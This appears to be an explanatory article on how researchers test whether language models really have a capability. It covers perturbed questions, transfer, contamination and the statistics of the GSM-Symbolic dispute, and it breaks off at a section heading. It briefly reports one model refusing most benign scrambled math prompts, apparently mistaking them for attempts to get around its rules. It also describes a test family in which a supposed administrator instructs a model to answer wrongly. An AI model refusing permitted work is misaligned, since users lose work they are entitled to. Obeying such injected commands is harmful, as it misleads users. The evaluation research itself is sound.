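# Testing whether a language model has a capability: changed inputs, transfer to new tasks, and training history

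## What a correct answer does and does not show

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions, write essays or produce computer code. Researchers and companies measure these models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items and a rule for scoring them. They often claim, based on the score, that the model has a capability, such as reasoning or arithmetic. A capability is something a model can do reliably across the range of inputs that the claimed ability covers. Correct answers are evidence of a capability, but they may have other explanations. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or some feature of the test may reveal the answers. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model can have a capability and fail a test of it for unrelated reasons.

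To tell these cases apart, researchers change the input, test whether success carries over to new kinds of task, and track performance through training. The reasoning behind all three kinds of method is older than computers, and its standard example is the horse Clever Hans.

In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to add, read and tell the time, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then explained the performance through experiments, which he describes in *Clever Hans*. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Hans tapped the numeral on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number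 into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When Pfungst repeated each problem after the men knew the sum, Hans got 29 of 31.

Tests with large blinders showed that Hans also needed to see the questioner. He answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Pfungst also ruled out tiredness by alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders were much less clear. In 39 of 108 trials, the experimenters could not tell whether Hans had looked around the edge, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem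 that Hans could answer without seeing anyone.

The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then gave this cue deliberately. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. Pfungst could now predict the horse's wrong answers, which supports his explanation better than a longer list of failures would have.

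In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the case of Hans as a model for testing AI. She offers six principles. First, researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines. Second, they should doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and design controls for rival explanations. Third, they should vary the test items to check robustness and generalisation. The other three principles are to ask what mechanism produces the answers, to separate performance from competence, and to study failures and publish negative results.

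Controls can also be disputed, as another of Mitchell's cases shows. A 2007 paper reported that infants as young as six months preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new scenes differed in subtle ways that might have kept infants from recognising the climber's goal. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. Disputes over language models often follow the same pattern. Someone changes a test to remove a shortcut, scores fall, and a critic replies that the change made the test harder in some other way.

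### How developers make a language model and how researchers score it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers that developers set by training the model.

The longest stage is usually pretraining. Developers give the model a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters step by step so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The training objective does not distinguish a general rule from a memorised passage if both predict the text equally well. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model on example conversations and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that an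 automatic checker accepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, has students build a small chatbot through these stages, with a "mid-training" stage after pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and researchers also use it in experiments. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. Researchers can give the same test to a series of checkpoints and plot how performance developed, but commercial developers rarely release theirs.

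Researchers have two main ways to score a test. In the more familiar one, the model generates an answer token by token, and a program, a person or another model compares it with the correct answer. Generation usually involves some random sampling, so the answer can differ between runs.

The alternative is to read the model's probabilities without asking it anything. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it:

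log P(t₁ … tₙ) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

To test grammar, for example, a researcher can compare "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" with the same sentence using "is" instead of "are". The item counts as correct if the model gives the grammatical version a higher log probability. The two sentences should be nearly identical, because length and rare words also lower the log probability. Comparing log probabilities can give a different result from asking the model for a judgement. Mitchell cites work by Hu and Frank on small models that gave grammatical sentences higher log probabilities but did poorly when asked for a judgement.

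Many current systems also include code around the model that builds its prompts, calls external tools and processes its answers. Van Duijn and colleagues call this code the harness. A score from such a system measures the model and the harness together.

### Competence, performance and construct validity

A test records performance, the model's behaviour, but is meant to assess competence, the underlying ability. Linguists have long used this distinction to separate a speaker's knowledge of grammar from slips of the tongue and lapses of memory. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, point out that a language model may score highly by means that have little to do with the ability being tested, and that its errors may not mean that it lacks the ability.

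A test taker can fail a test despite having the ability it measures. In developmental psychology, Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not know that hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists instead blamed short memory or poor coordination. A language model can similarly fail because of task demands, which are whatever a test requires beyond the ability it measures, such as following an output format or keeping track of a long prompt. Millière and Buckner add that a claim that some outside limitation caused a failure needs evidence of its own, because otherwise it can excuse any failure.

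Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. A weakness in any of the three affects what the score means. GSM8K also requires reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

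Tests that psychologists or examiners have validated on people are not automatically valid for language models. Millière and Buckner argue that a test's validity depends on assumptions about how the test-taker arrives at the answers. An examiner can assume that a medical student has not read most of the past papers and model answers on the internet, but cannot safely assume this of a language model.

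Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark designers deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, then used keyword searches and screening, partly by a language model, to narrow them to 445 that introduced benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these articles.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmark articles |
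|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| A contested definition, among articles that gave one | 47.8% |
| Items reused from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample ends in 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, by this count, five in six benchmark designers reported no uncertainty estimate, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a small gap between two models is real.

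Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by the articles that introduced them, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Two "reasoning" benchmarks often ranked the models no more alike than a "reasoning" and a "knowledge" benchmark did, although they should have if the two kinds of benchmark measured different things. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer-and-scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

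One example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to know. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

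These correlations do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability, which may raise a strong model's scores on everything, so scores for two distinct abilities could still rise together. The result does give reason to doubt that a benchmark's label describes what it measures.

### Memory, shortcuts and the predictions that separate them

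Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because people reproduce and discuss benchmarks online, and hard to detect because searching for matching text misses paraphrases. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did much worse than its reported results on programming-contest problems absent from its training data. Bean and colleagues describe a slower process with a similar effect, in which developers keep choosing methods that raise the score on a popular benchmark, and the methods become tailored to that benchmark.

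A model can also answer a question correctly without having seen that exact question in training, by interpolating from similar questions and answers in its training data. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term she takes from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. A shortcut, by contrast, is a feature that makes it possible to answer correctly without the ability the test should measure, as the questioner's head movement did for Hans.

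Suppose a test asks how many rolls remain after a baker makes 24 and sells 9. A model could answer 15 because it memorised the item, because it subtracts the smaller number from the larger in any problem with the word "remain", or because it can work out what happened to the rolls. If the numbers change to 31 and 8, the memorised answer is wrong, but the subtraction shortcut still gives the correct 23. If the baker also makes 6 more rolls in the afternoon, the right answer becomes 29 and the shortcut fails too. Changing only the numbers would therefore rule out a memorised answer but not the shortcut.

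A perturbation is a controlled change to a test item. Transfer is success on a kind of task that differs in a specified way from those the model trained on. For example, a model trained on problems about bank balances might solve timetable problems that require the same reasoning about quantities. Training history shows which items improved together and which improved only after the model had trained on them, evidence that no test of the finished model can provide. The rival predictions for idealised cases are as follows.

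| | The input changes | The task is new | Over the course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model has the ability** | Answers stay right, and change when the correct answer changes | Success carries over as far as the claimed ability extends | Familiar and unseen items that need the ability improve together |
| **The model memorised the items** | Accuracy falls, often with the old answer in place of the new one | Little or no success | Items improve after the model trains on them, and unseen items lag behind |
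| **The model uses a shortcut** | Answers stay right while the cue remains useful, and fail when it misleads | Success only where the same cue works | Items that fit the cue improve, and items that contradict it stay poor or get worse |

A model may compute some answers and recall others, so its average score will fall between the rows. Results are especially hard to match to the first row, because a model that has the ability can still fail when a question is longer or stranger. Pfungst could deal with the equivalent problem by leaving the blinders on and stepping into view. A good perturbation experiment needs a comparable control, such as an equally long change that leaves the suspected shortcut intact.

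Approximate retrieval is harder to classify, because a model that relies on it can still answer correctly after small changes to an item but fail after larger ones. How much an altered item differs from anything in the training data therefore matters as much as whether the researcher altered it. Outsiders can seldom measure that difference when the developer keeps the data private.

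## Rewriting test questions without changing what they ask

In an invariance test, researchers change a part of a question that doesn't affect the answer, give a model both versions, and expect the same answer to each. In the earlier problem about a baker who makes 24 rolls and sells 9, the answer is still 15 if the baker becomes a grocer, the text contains a spelling mistake, or the shop stands next to a church. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites an early example in CheckList, a 2020 method for checking language software.

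Different changes test different rival explanations of a right answer.

| Change | The baker problem after the change | Rival explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "A baker had 24 rolls and found buyers for 9. How many are left?" | The model recognises the wording of a question it has seen |
| Added noise | The same text with misspelled words | The model depends on exact strings of characters |
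| Irrelevant context | An extra sentence puts the shop 3 streets from the station | The model uses every number or key word it finds |
| Re-encoded text | Every word runs backwards, and the prompt explains how to read it | The model depends on the usual appearance of a question |
| Freshly written equivalent | A library owns 40 books and lends out 12 | The model memorised the item or a close copy |

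Subtracting the smaller number from the larger still works as a shortcut for every version in the table except the one with the extra number. Reading backwards adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. Freshly written questions have new answers, so researchers have to show that the questions are as hard as the old ones.

### New questions of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for memorisation by commissioning GSM1k, a new 1,205-problem version of GSM8K, the set of school word problems described earlier. Human writers produced the problems without using language models, after seeing three GSM8K problems and a target number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed.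 The team also discarded problems until the answers in GSM1k and GSM8K were of similar size, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

Several checks suggested that the two sets were equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed in with four GSM8K problems and succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. Both models are weak at arithmetic, though, so their scores might not have shown a real difference in difficulty.

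Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, according to the revised paper, which includes results up to July 2024. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation of the text probably does not fully explain the drops.

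Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still answered more than half of it correctly, so it had both an inflated score and some ability. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed test questions from the training data of its largest model alone. They think it is more likely that a strong enough model learns elementary reasoning even if it has seen the test. They could not inspect the training data to confirm this.

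Writing and checking a thousand problems is expensive, and developers may eventually train on those too. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing fixed questions with small programs that generate new versions of them. They converted part of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into programs of this kind, called the result MATH(), and planned to publish a new set of generated questions every quarter. Their "reasoning gap" measures how much worse a model does on the new versions than on the originals, and they set a gap of zero as a goal for developers.

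Zhang and colleagues read the results as evidence of substantial contamination in MATH, even for the leading models, which had shown almost none on school arithmetic. Both findings can be true because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, and a model may be able to solve one kind of problem but not the other. Zhang and colleagues also note that the functional method covers only a small share of possible problems, because it varies the numbers in existing ones. A model that has memorised the steps for one problem can repeat them with new numbers. Awkward numbers can also make the calculation harder, which is a problem for GSM-Symbolic too, a disputed set of templates based on GSM8K.

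### New names and new settings for hard problems

Changing only the names in a problem avoids the difficulty with numbers. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this for 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students in North America. They made four versions of each problem by renaming its variables and fixed quantities, without changing the equations or the answer. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, for instance, the volume *V* became "volume" in one version, the unrelated word "calendar" in the second, the misleading name "surfacearea" in the third, and a meaningless string of letters in the fourth.

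They also made a fifth version, a "kernel" rewrite, which changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. A program produced it by breaking the official solution into linked steps, describing each step in general terms, and applying those steps to new mathematical objects. Five copies of OpenAI's o3 model then judged each rewrite, which passed only if all five accepted it twice in a row. The researchers checked a tenth of the accepted rewrites by hand.

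Across 18 models, descriptive names left accuracy almost unchanged, while unrelated, misleading and meaningless names lowered it slightly. The kernel rewrites lowered it much more for every model that could solve a meaningful share of the originals, and the gap stayed large for the strongest models. Hao and colleagues then gave the models the beginning of an expert's solution to the versions they had failed. With this help, the models solved many of the renamed problems but few of the kernel rewrites. Hao and colleagues conclude that strong models cope well with changed names but have trouble applying a plan in a new setting.

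The evidence about names is more convincing than the evidence about plans, because a kernel rewrite can be harder than the original. In the buoy problem, the original answer is a simple ratio, (2/5)√5. The rewrite replaces two cones with one, and the answer becomes the root of a cubic equation:

15(h/r)³ − 32(h/r)² + 96(h/r) − 128 = 0

A student could follow the same plan in both versions of a question and make a mistake only in the rewrite. To tell such a mistake from not knowing the plan, researchers would need to show that people who know the plan solve both versions equally often, as Zhang and colleagues tried to do for GSM1k.

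### Scrambled text with the decoding rule supplied

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the mathematics exactly as it was and changed the text far more severely. They applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition:

| Kind of transformation | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Word substitutions (3) | Double negatives appear before numbers and adjectives, words swap with their opposites, or terms gain meaningless wrappers such as "3(p)" for "p" |
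| Mixed problems (3) | Two problems alternate line by line, word by word or character by character |
| Reversals (3) | The sentences run in reverse order, the words run in reverse order, or the letters within each word do |
| Grids (4) | The text runs along rows, down and up columns, around a rectangle, or in a zigzag between dots |

Each transformation is reversible, and the researchers wrote programs that recovered the original problem from the changed text. They told the model in plain English how to decode the text, except for the double negatives, which need no explanation. They also instructed it to recover the problem before solving it. A person with pen and paper could have followed the same decoding instructions.

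Golikov and colleagues tested eight models: three commercial ones from early 2026 and five open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Across the transformations, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open-weight. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 52% because it refused most of the prompts with rearranged characters, and refusals were counted as wrong answers. Its average drop is therefore not evidence that it was unable to solve the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, but they did not test this.

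The open-weight models' failures are also hard to interpret, because the models had to decode the scrambled text as well as solve the problem. On the 2024 problems, Gemini answered 99% correctly when the text snaked back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1%. The mathematics was identical in both grids, so the difference must come from reading them. Writing the text in columns separates letters that would normally share a token. Golikov and colleagues recognise this problem with tokens, but they also conclude that the models' reasoning is "overfit to standard textual formatting". If a model never recovered the problem from the grid, its wrong answer doesn't show whether it could reason about it.

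The limit on answer length also makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers capped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted any answer that reached the cap as a failure. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer on the rectangle task and got none right, so it probably ran out of space on some attempts.

Golikov and colleagues removed decoding from the test by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on a problem that came after others, while the commercial models were less affected. While working on the last problem, some open-weight models still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention in the middle and late layers to the earlier ones. Models use attention to draw on earlier text, so this may be why accuracy fell. The experiment shows that a model's own long working can reduce its accuracy, but not how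 many failures on scrambled text were failures to decode. A direct test would score the decoded problem separately and count mathematical errors only where the model had decoded it correctly.

A good result doesn't rule out memorisation either. Once a model has decoded the text, it has the original AIME problem and could recall the published answer. GPT-5.4's small drop is good evidence that it can decode unfamiliar text and continue with a problem. Newly written problems are needed to test whether it then solves the problem or remembers the answer.

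### Degrees of change

Testing one version of each change can show that a model fails, but not how much change it tolerates, so Golsefid varied the severity. Starting from 100 GSM8K problems, she used a language model to generate variants in seven families, with up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks, some of them done by language models, accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 variants. For most families, the level depends on how much of the original character sequence was altered. For conflicting instructions, it depends on how forceful the added instruction is, from a mild suggestion to a command presented as coming from an administrator.

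She reports a "collapse point" for each model and family, which is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unchanged problems. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 98% of the unchanged problems correctly, so its threshold is about 78%. Microsoft's smaller Phi-4 mini started at 72%, so its threshold is about 58%.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
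|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Spelling and character noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Layout | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding on the same topic | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

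GPT-4o mini did better than Phi-4 mini on the unchanged problems, but irrelevant sentences made it collapse at the lowest level, while Phi-4 mini did not collapse at any level. The ordinary benchmark score would not have shown this difference. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the table is more useful for illustrating the method than for describing current systems.

Two of the families measure something other than arithmetic. One tests whether a model can decide which instructions to follow, for example when a supposed administrator tells it to give a wrong answer. The last family makes the question unanswerable, in a different way at each of its five levels, and a good response says that there is no answer. Most of the models had the most trouble with questions that contained an impossible premise. Golsefid's overall results combine all the families, so they show o4-mini falling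 from 98% to 65% at level 5, even though it never collapsed on any of the first five families. Anyone who saw only the combined figure could conclude that rewording had made it worse at arithmetic.

### Capability as an average over wordings

With so many possible changes, researchers need to decide which ones a model should be able to handle. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, suggest treating capability as expected performance over the "natural perturbations" of a question, meaning the different ways in which people might plausibly ask it. They write the score on question *i* as:

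φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying performance on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording, and εᵢ is random error. They assume the wording effects average to zero over all natural wordings. A benchmark normally has only one wording per question, and the same people often write all the questions in a similar style. The wording effects may then push many scores in the same direction, and adding more questions in that style will not remove the bias.

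Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks such as finding a rhyme and detecting sarcasm. They asked each question in 20 alternative wordings. Average accuracy on the alternatives differed from accuracy on the original wording by up to 15 percentage points. The same alternative wordings could raise one model's score and lower another's, and some rankings changed. On questions about causation, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than the larger with the original wording but lower with the alternatives. In a preliminary test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions.

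Accuracy on individual questions varied much more, typically by 10 to 50 points around the question's average. Some of this spread comes from chance, however, because the models chose their answers partly at random. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, show how to separate the two by sampling several answers to each of several paraphrases. One of their questions is who became British prime minister after Arthur Balfour, which they also phrase as who succeeded him. The total variance in the answers then splits into two parts:

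total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the averages of the wordings

Suppose one model is right half the time on every wording of a question, while another is always right on half the wordings and always wrong on the rest. Both have an expected accuracy of 50%, so Jo and Wilson's definition treats them as equally capable on that question. But a user could improve only the second model's answers by rephrasing. All the variance is within wordings for the first model and between wordings for the second, so reporting this split alongside the average would distinguish them.

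The definition also depends on which wordings count as natural. Nobody knows the true distribution of wordings, as Jo and Wilson acknowledge, so evaluators have to choose how to generate paraphrases. Under most choices, a failure on text written around the edge of a rectangle would count for very little, much less than a failure on a common spelling mistake. Jo and Wilson therefore ask evaluators to state what a score is meant to mean and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed.

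### Whether the same internal process produces the answers

A model can give the same answer to two versions of a question but compute it differently, and researchers with access to the model's parameters can look for this. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compares the internal connections that a model uses for different versions of a task. Sun disables each connection in turn and scores its importance by how much performance changes. He calls the full set of scores a "soft circuit". If the connections rank in nearly the same order of importance for two groups of questions, the model probably handles both groups similarly.

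Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters. He sorted the problems into 64 groups by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. A model that had learned addition should treat 12345 + 67 and 67 + 12345 alike, since order doesn't affect the sum. Gemma failed this invariance test. In some cases, reversing the order changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Its internal processing showed the same weakness, with noticeably different circuits used depending on whether the longer number came first or second.

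In another experiment, Sun gave the model phi-1.5 logical expressions made from "true", "false" and "not". Adding brackets to such an expression does not change its value, but it changed the circuits the model used and lowered accuracy by 40%. When expressions also contain "and", brackets can change the order of operations and therefore the answer. A competent model should process those two versions differently, and phi-1.5 did use different circuits for them. A stable circuit is therefore a good sign only when the change should not affect the answer.

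Sun found that stable circuits tended to go with stable accuracy in a few small models, but he did not test whether altering a circuit made the model generalise better. Circuits can also look unstable when the model's method of calculation has not changed, because different sets of connections can carry out the same procedure. Sun regards such duplication as a weakness in itself, because he expects a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms to generalise better.

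## The GSM-Symbolic dispute and how to tell a real drop from noise

When a model scores a few points lower on altered questions, the drop may be real or due to chance. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about which explains the drops on GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on GSM8K's school word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) presented their results in *GSM-Symbolic* as evidence that language models imitate reasoning instead of doing it. Later analyses found that most of the drops on the basic variations were too small to distinguish from chance, and that the new questions contained larger numbers than the old ones.

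### One hundred questions, fifty versions of each

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Each template has conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as a rule that it must be a whole number. They filled in every template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test. They tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

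GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of the questions, with one or two added clauses that affect the answer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. One added clause cuts the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and another gives a 25% discount on bills over $10.

A final version adds a clause that should not change the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

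| Accuracy (%) | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered accuracy more than new names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy much more than these changes did. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem first usually didn't restore its accuracy, though it helped some of the weaker models. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from all these results that current models are "not capable of genuine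 logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

### The error in a score on 100 questions

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard error of 3 percentage points:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03

About 95% of the time, the model would score between 84% and 96%. A drop of 3 points is one standard error, so on its own it is weak evidence of a real decline.

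Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this problem in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability (the p-value) of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model's true accuracy had not changed. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new names and numbers, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

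Two of those four results may come from errors in the published scores. For Gemma-7b, Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same accuracy and spread on the new questions for the basic model and the version trained to follow instructions. They also list identical figures for the two versions of Llama3-8b. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the tests in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. The basic Gemma-7b, which had the largest reported drop, from 50% to 26%, scored 48% on both sets. Llama3-8b had the largest reported rise, from 61% to 75%, but in the new run its score fell from 55% to 47%.

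Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that one model's score could differ by 12 to 15 points between the 50 versions of the test. Chance would produce a similar spread. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, averaged 82%. At that accuracy the standard error is 3.8 points, and 50 random samples typically span about four and a half standard errors, or 17 points. The model's observed spread was about 15 points.

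In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that treating each answer as a weighted coin toss is reasonable but not very useful for their purposes, because it ignores whether the model solved the original question. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, so changing the names should never turn a right answer into a wrong one, as it sometimes did with Gemma2-9b. They accepted that the drops they reported are not significant under their critics' assumptions and left readers to choose between the two views.

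Their reply supports a claim about consistency. A single answer that changes when the names in a problem change shows, without any significance test, that a model is not a perfect reasoner. But it doesn't show that the model had memorised the original questions, or that it can't reason at all. A model that solves 95% of freshly generated problems has some ability to solve them, even if it makes mistakes that a careful student would not.

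### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 independent results

If the 5,000 new questions were independent, a score of 90% on them would have a standard error of only 0.4 points. But they are 100 problems repeated 50 times. Suppose a model always solves 90 of the problems and always fails the other 10. Asking each one 50 times would say no more about its accuracy on other problems than asking once. If answers to versions of the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 questions would be worth about 196 independent ones:

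effective number = 5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 196

The original test also has only 100 questions, with one answer to each, and generating more variants doesn't reduce the error in its score.

A paired analysis makes better use of the data by comparing each original question with its own variants. Suppose accuracy on 100 questions falls from 90% to 87%. If three questions went from right to wrong and nothing else changed, the standard error of the drop would be 1.7 points. If 13 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, it would be 4.8 points. The average scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the answers to individual questions, which Ivanova and colleagues did not have.

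Długosz and colleagues collected them and analysed them with a mixed model, which combines effects common to all questions with a separate term for each one:

log(p/(1 − p)) = baseline + b₁ × variant + b₂ × number size + u(question)

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so b₁ measures the effect of using a new version. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. For Phi-2, the odds of a correct answer were about 12 times higher on a question one standard deviation easier than average than on an average question.

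Raising *e* to the power b₁ gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds, which lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 82%, or from 50% to 33%. To estimate the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of the 100 templates, keeping all versions of a problem together.

They tested 20 of the original 25 models, at first without accounting for number size. Eight of the 20 did significantly worse on the new versions. But with 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level is 64%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that is above its threshold. Phi-2's p-value was below 0.001, so its drop from 60% to 40% remained significant. The next smallest,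 Phi-3.5-mini's 0.013, was well above its threshold of 0.0026, so no other model's drop remained significant.

The other 19 models may also have been affected. In the new run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. A test built on 100 questions will often miss a real drop of that size. Even Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7-point drop was not statistically significant. Ivanova and colleagues had also looked for a shared trend in the original scores, using two overlapping sets of seven models chosen to be fairly independent. They found weak evidence of one, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.078.

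A shared trend still would not show why the scores fell. All the models answered the same questions, so if the new versions were harder, most scores would drop even if no model had memorised anything.

### Larger numbers in the new versions

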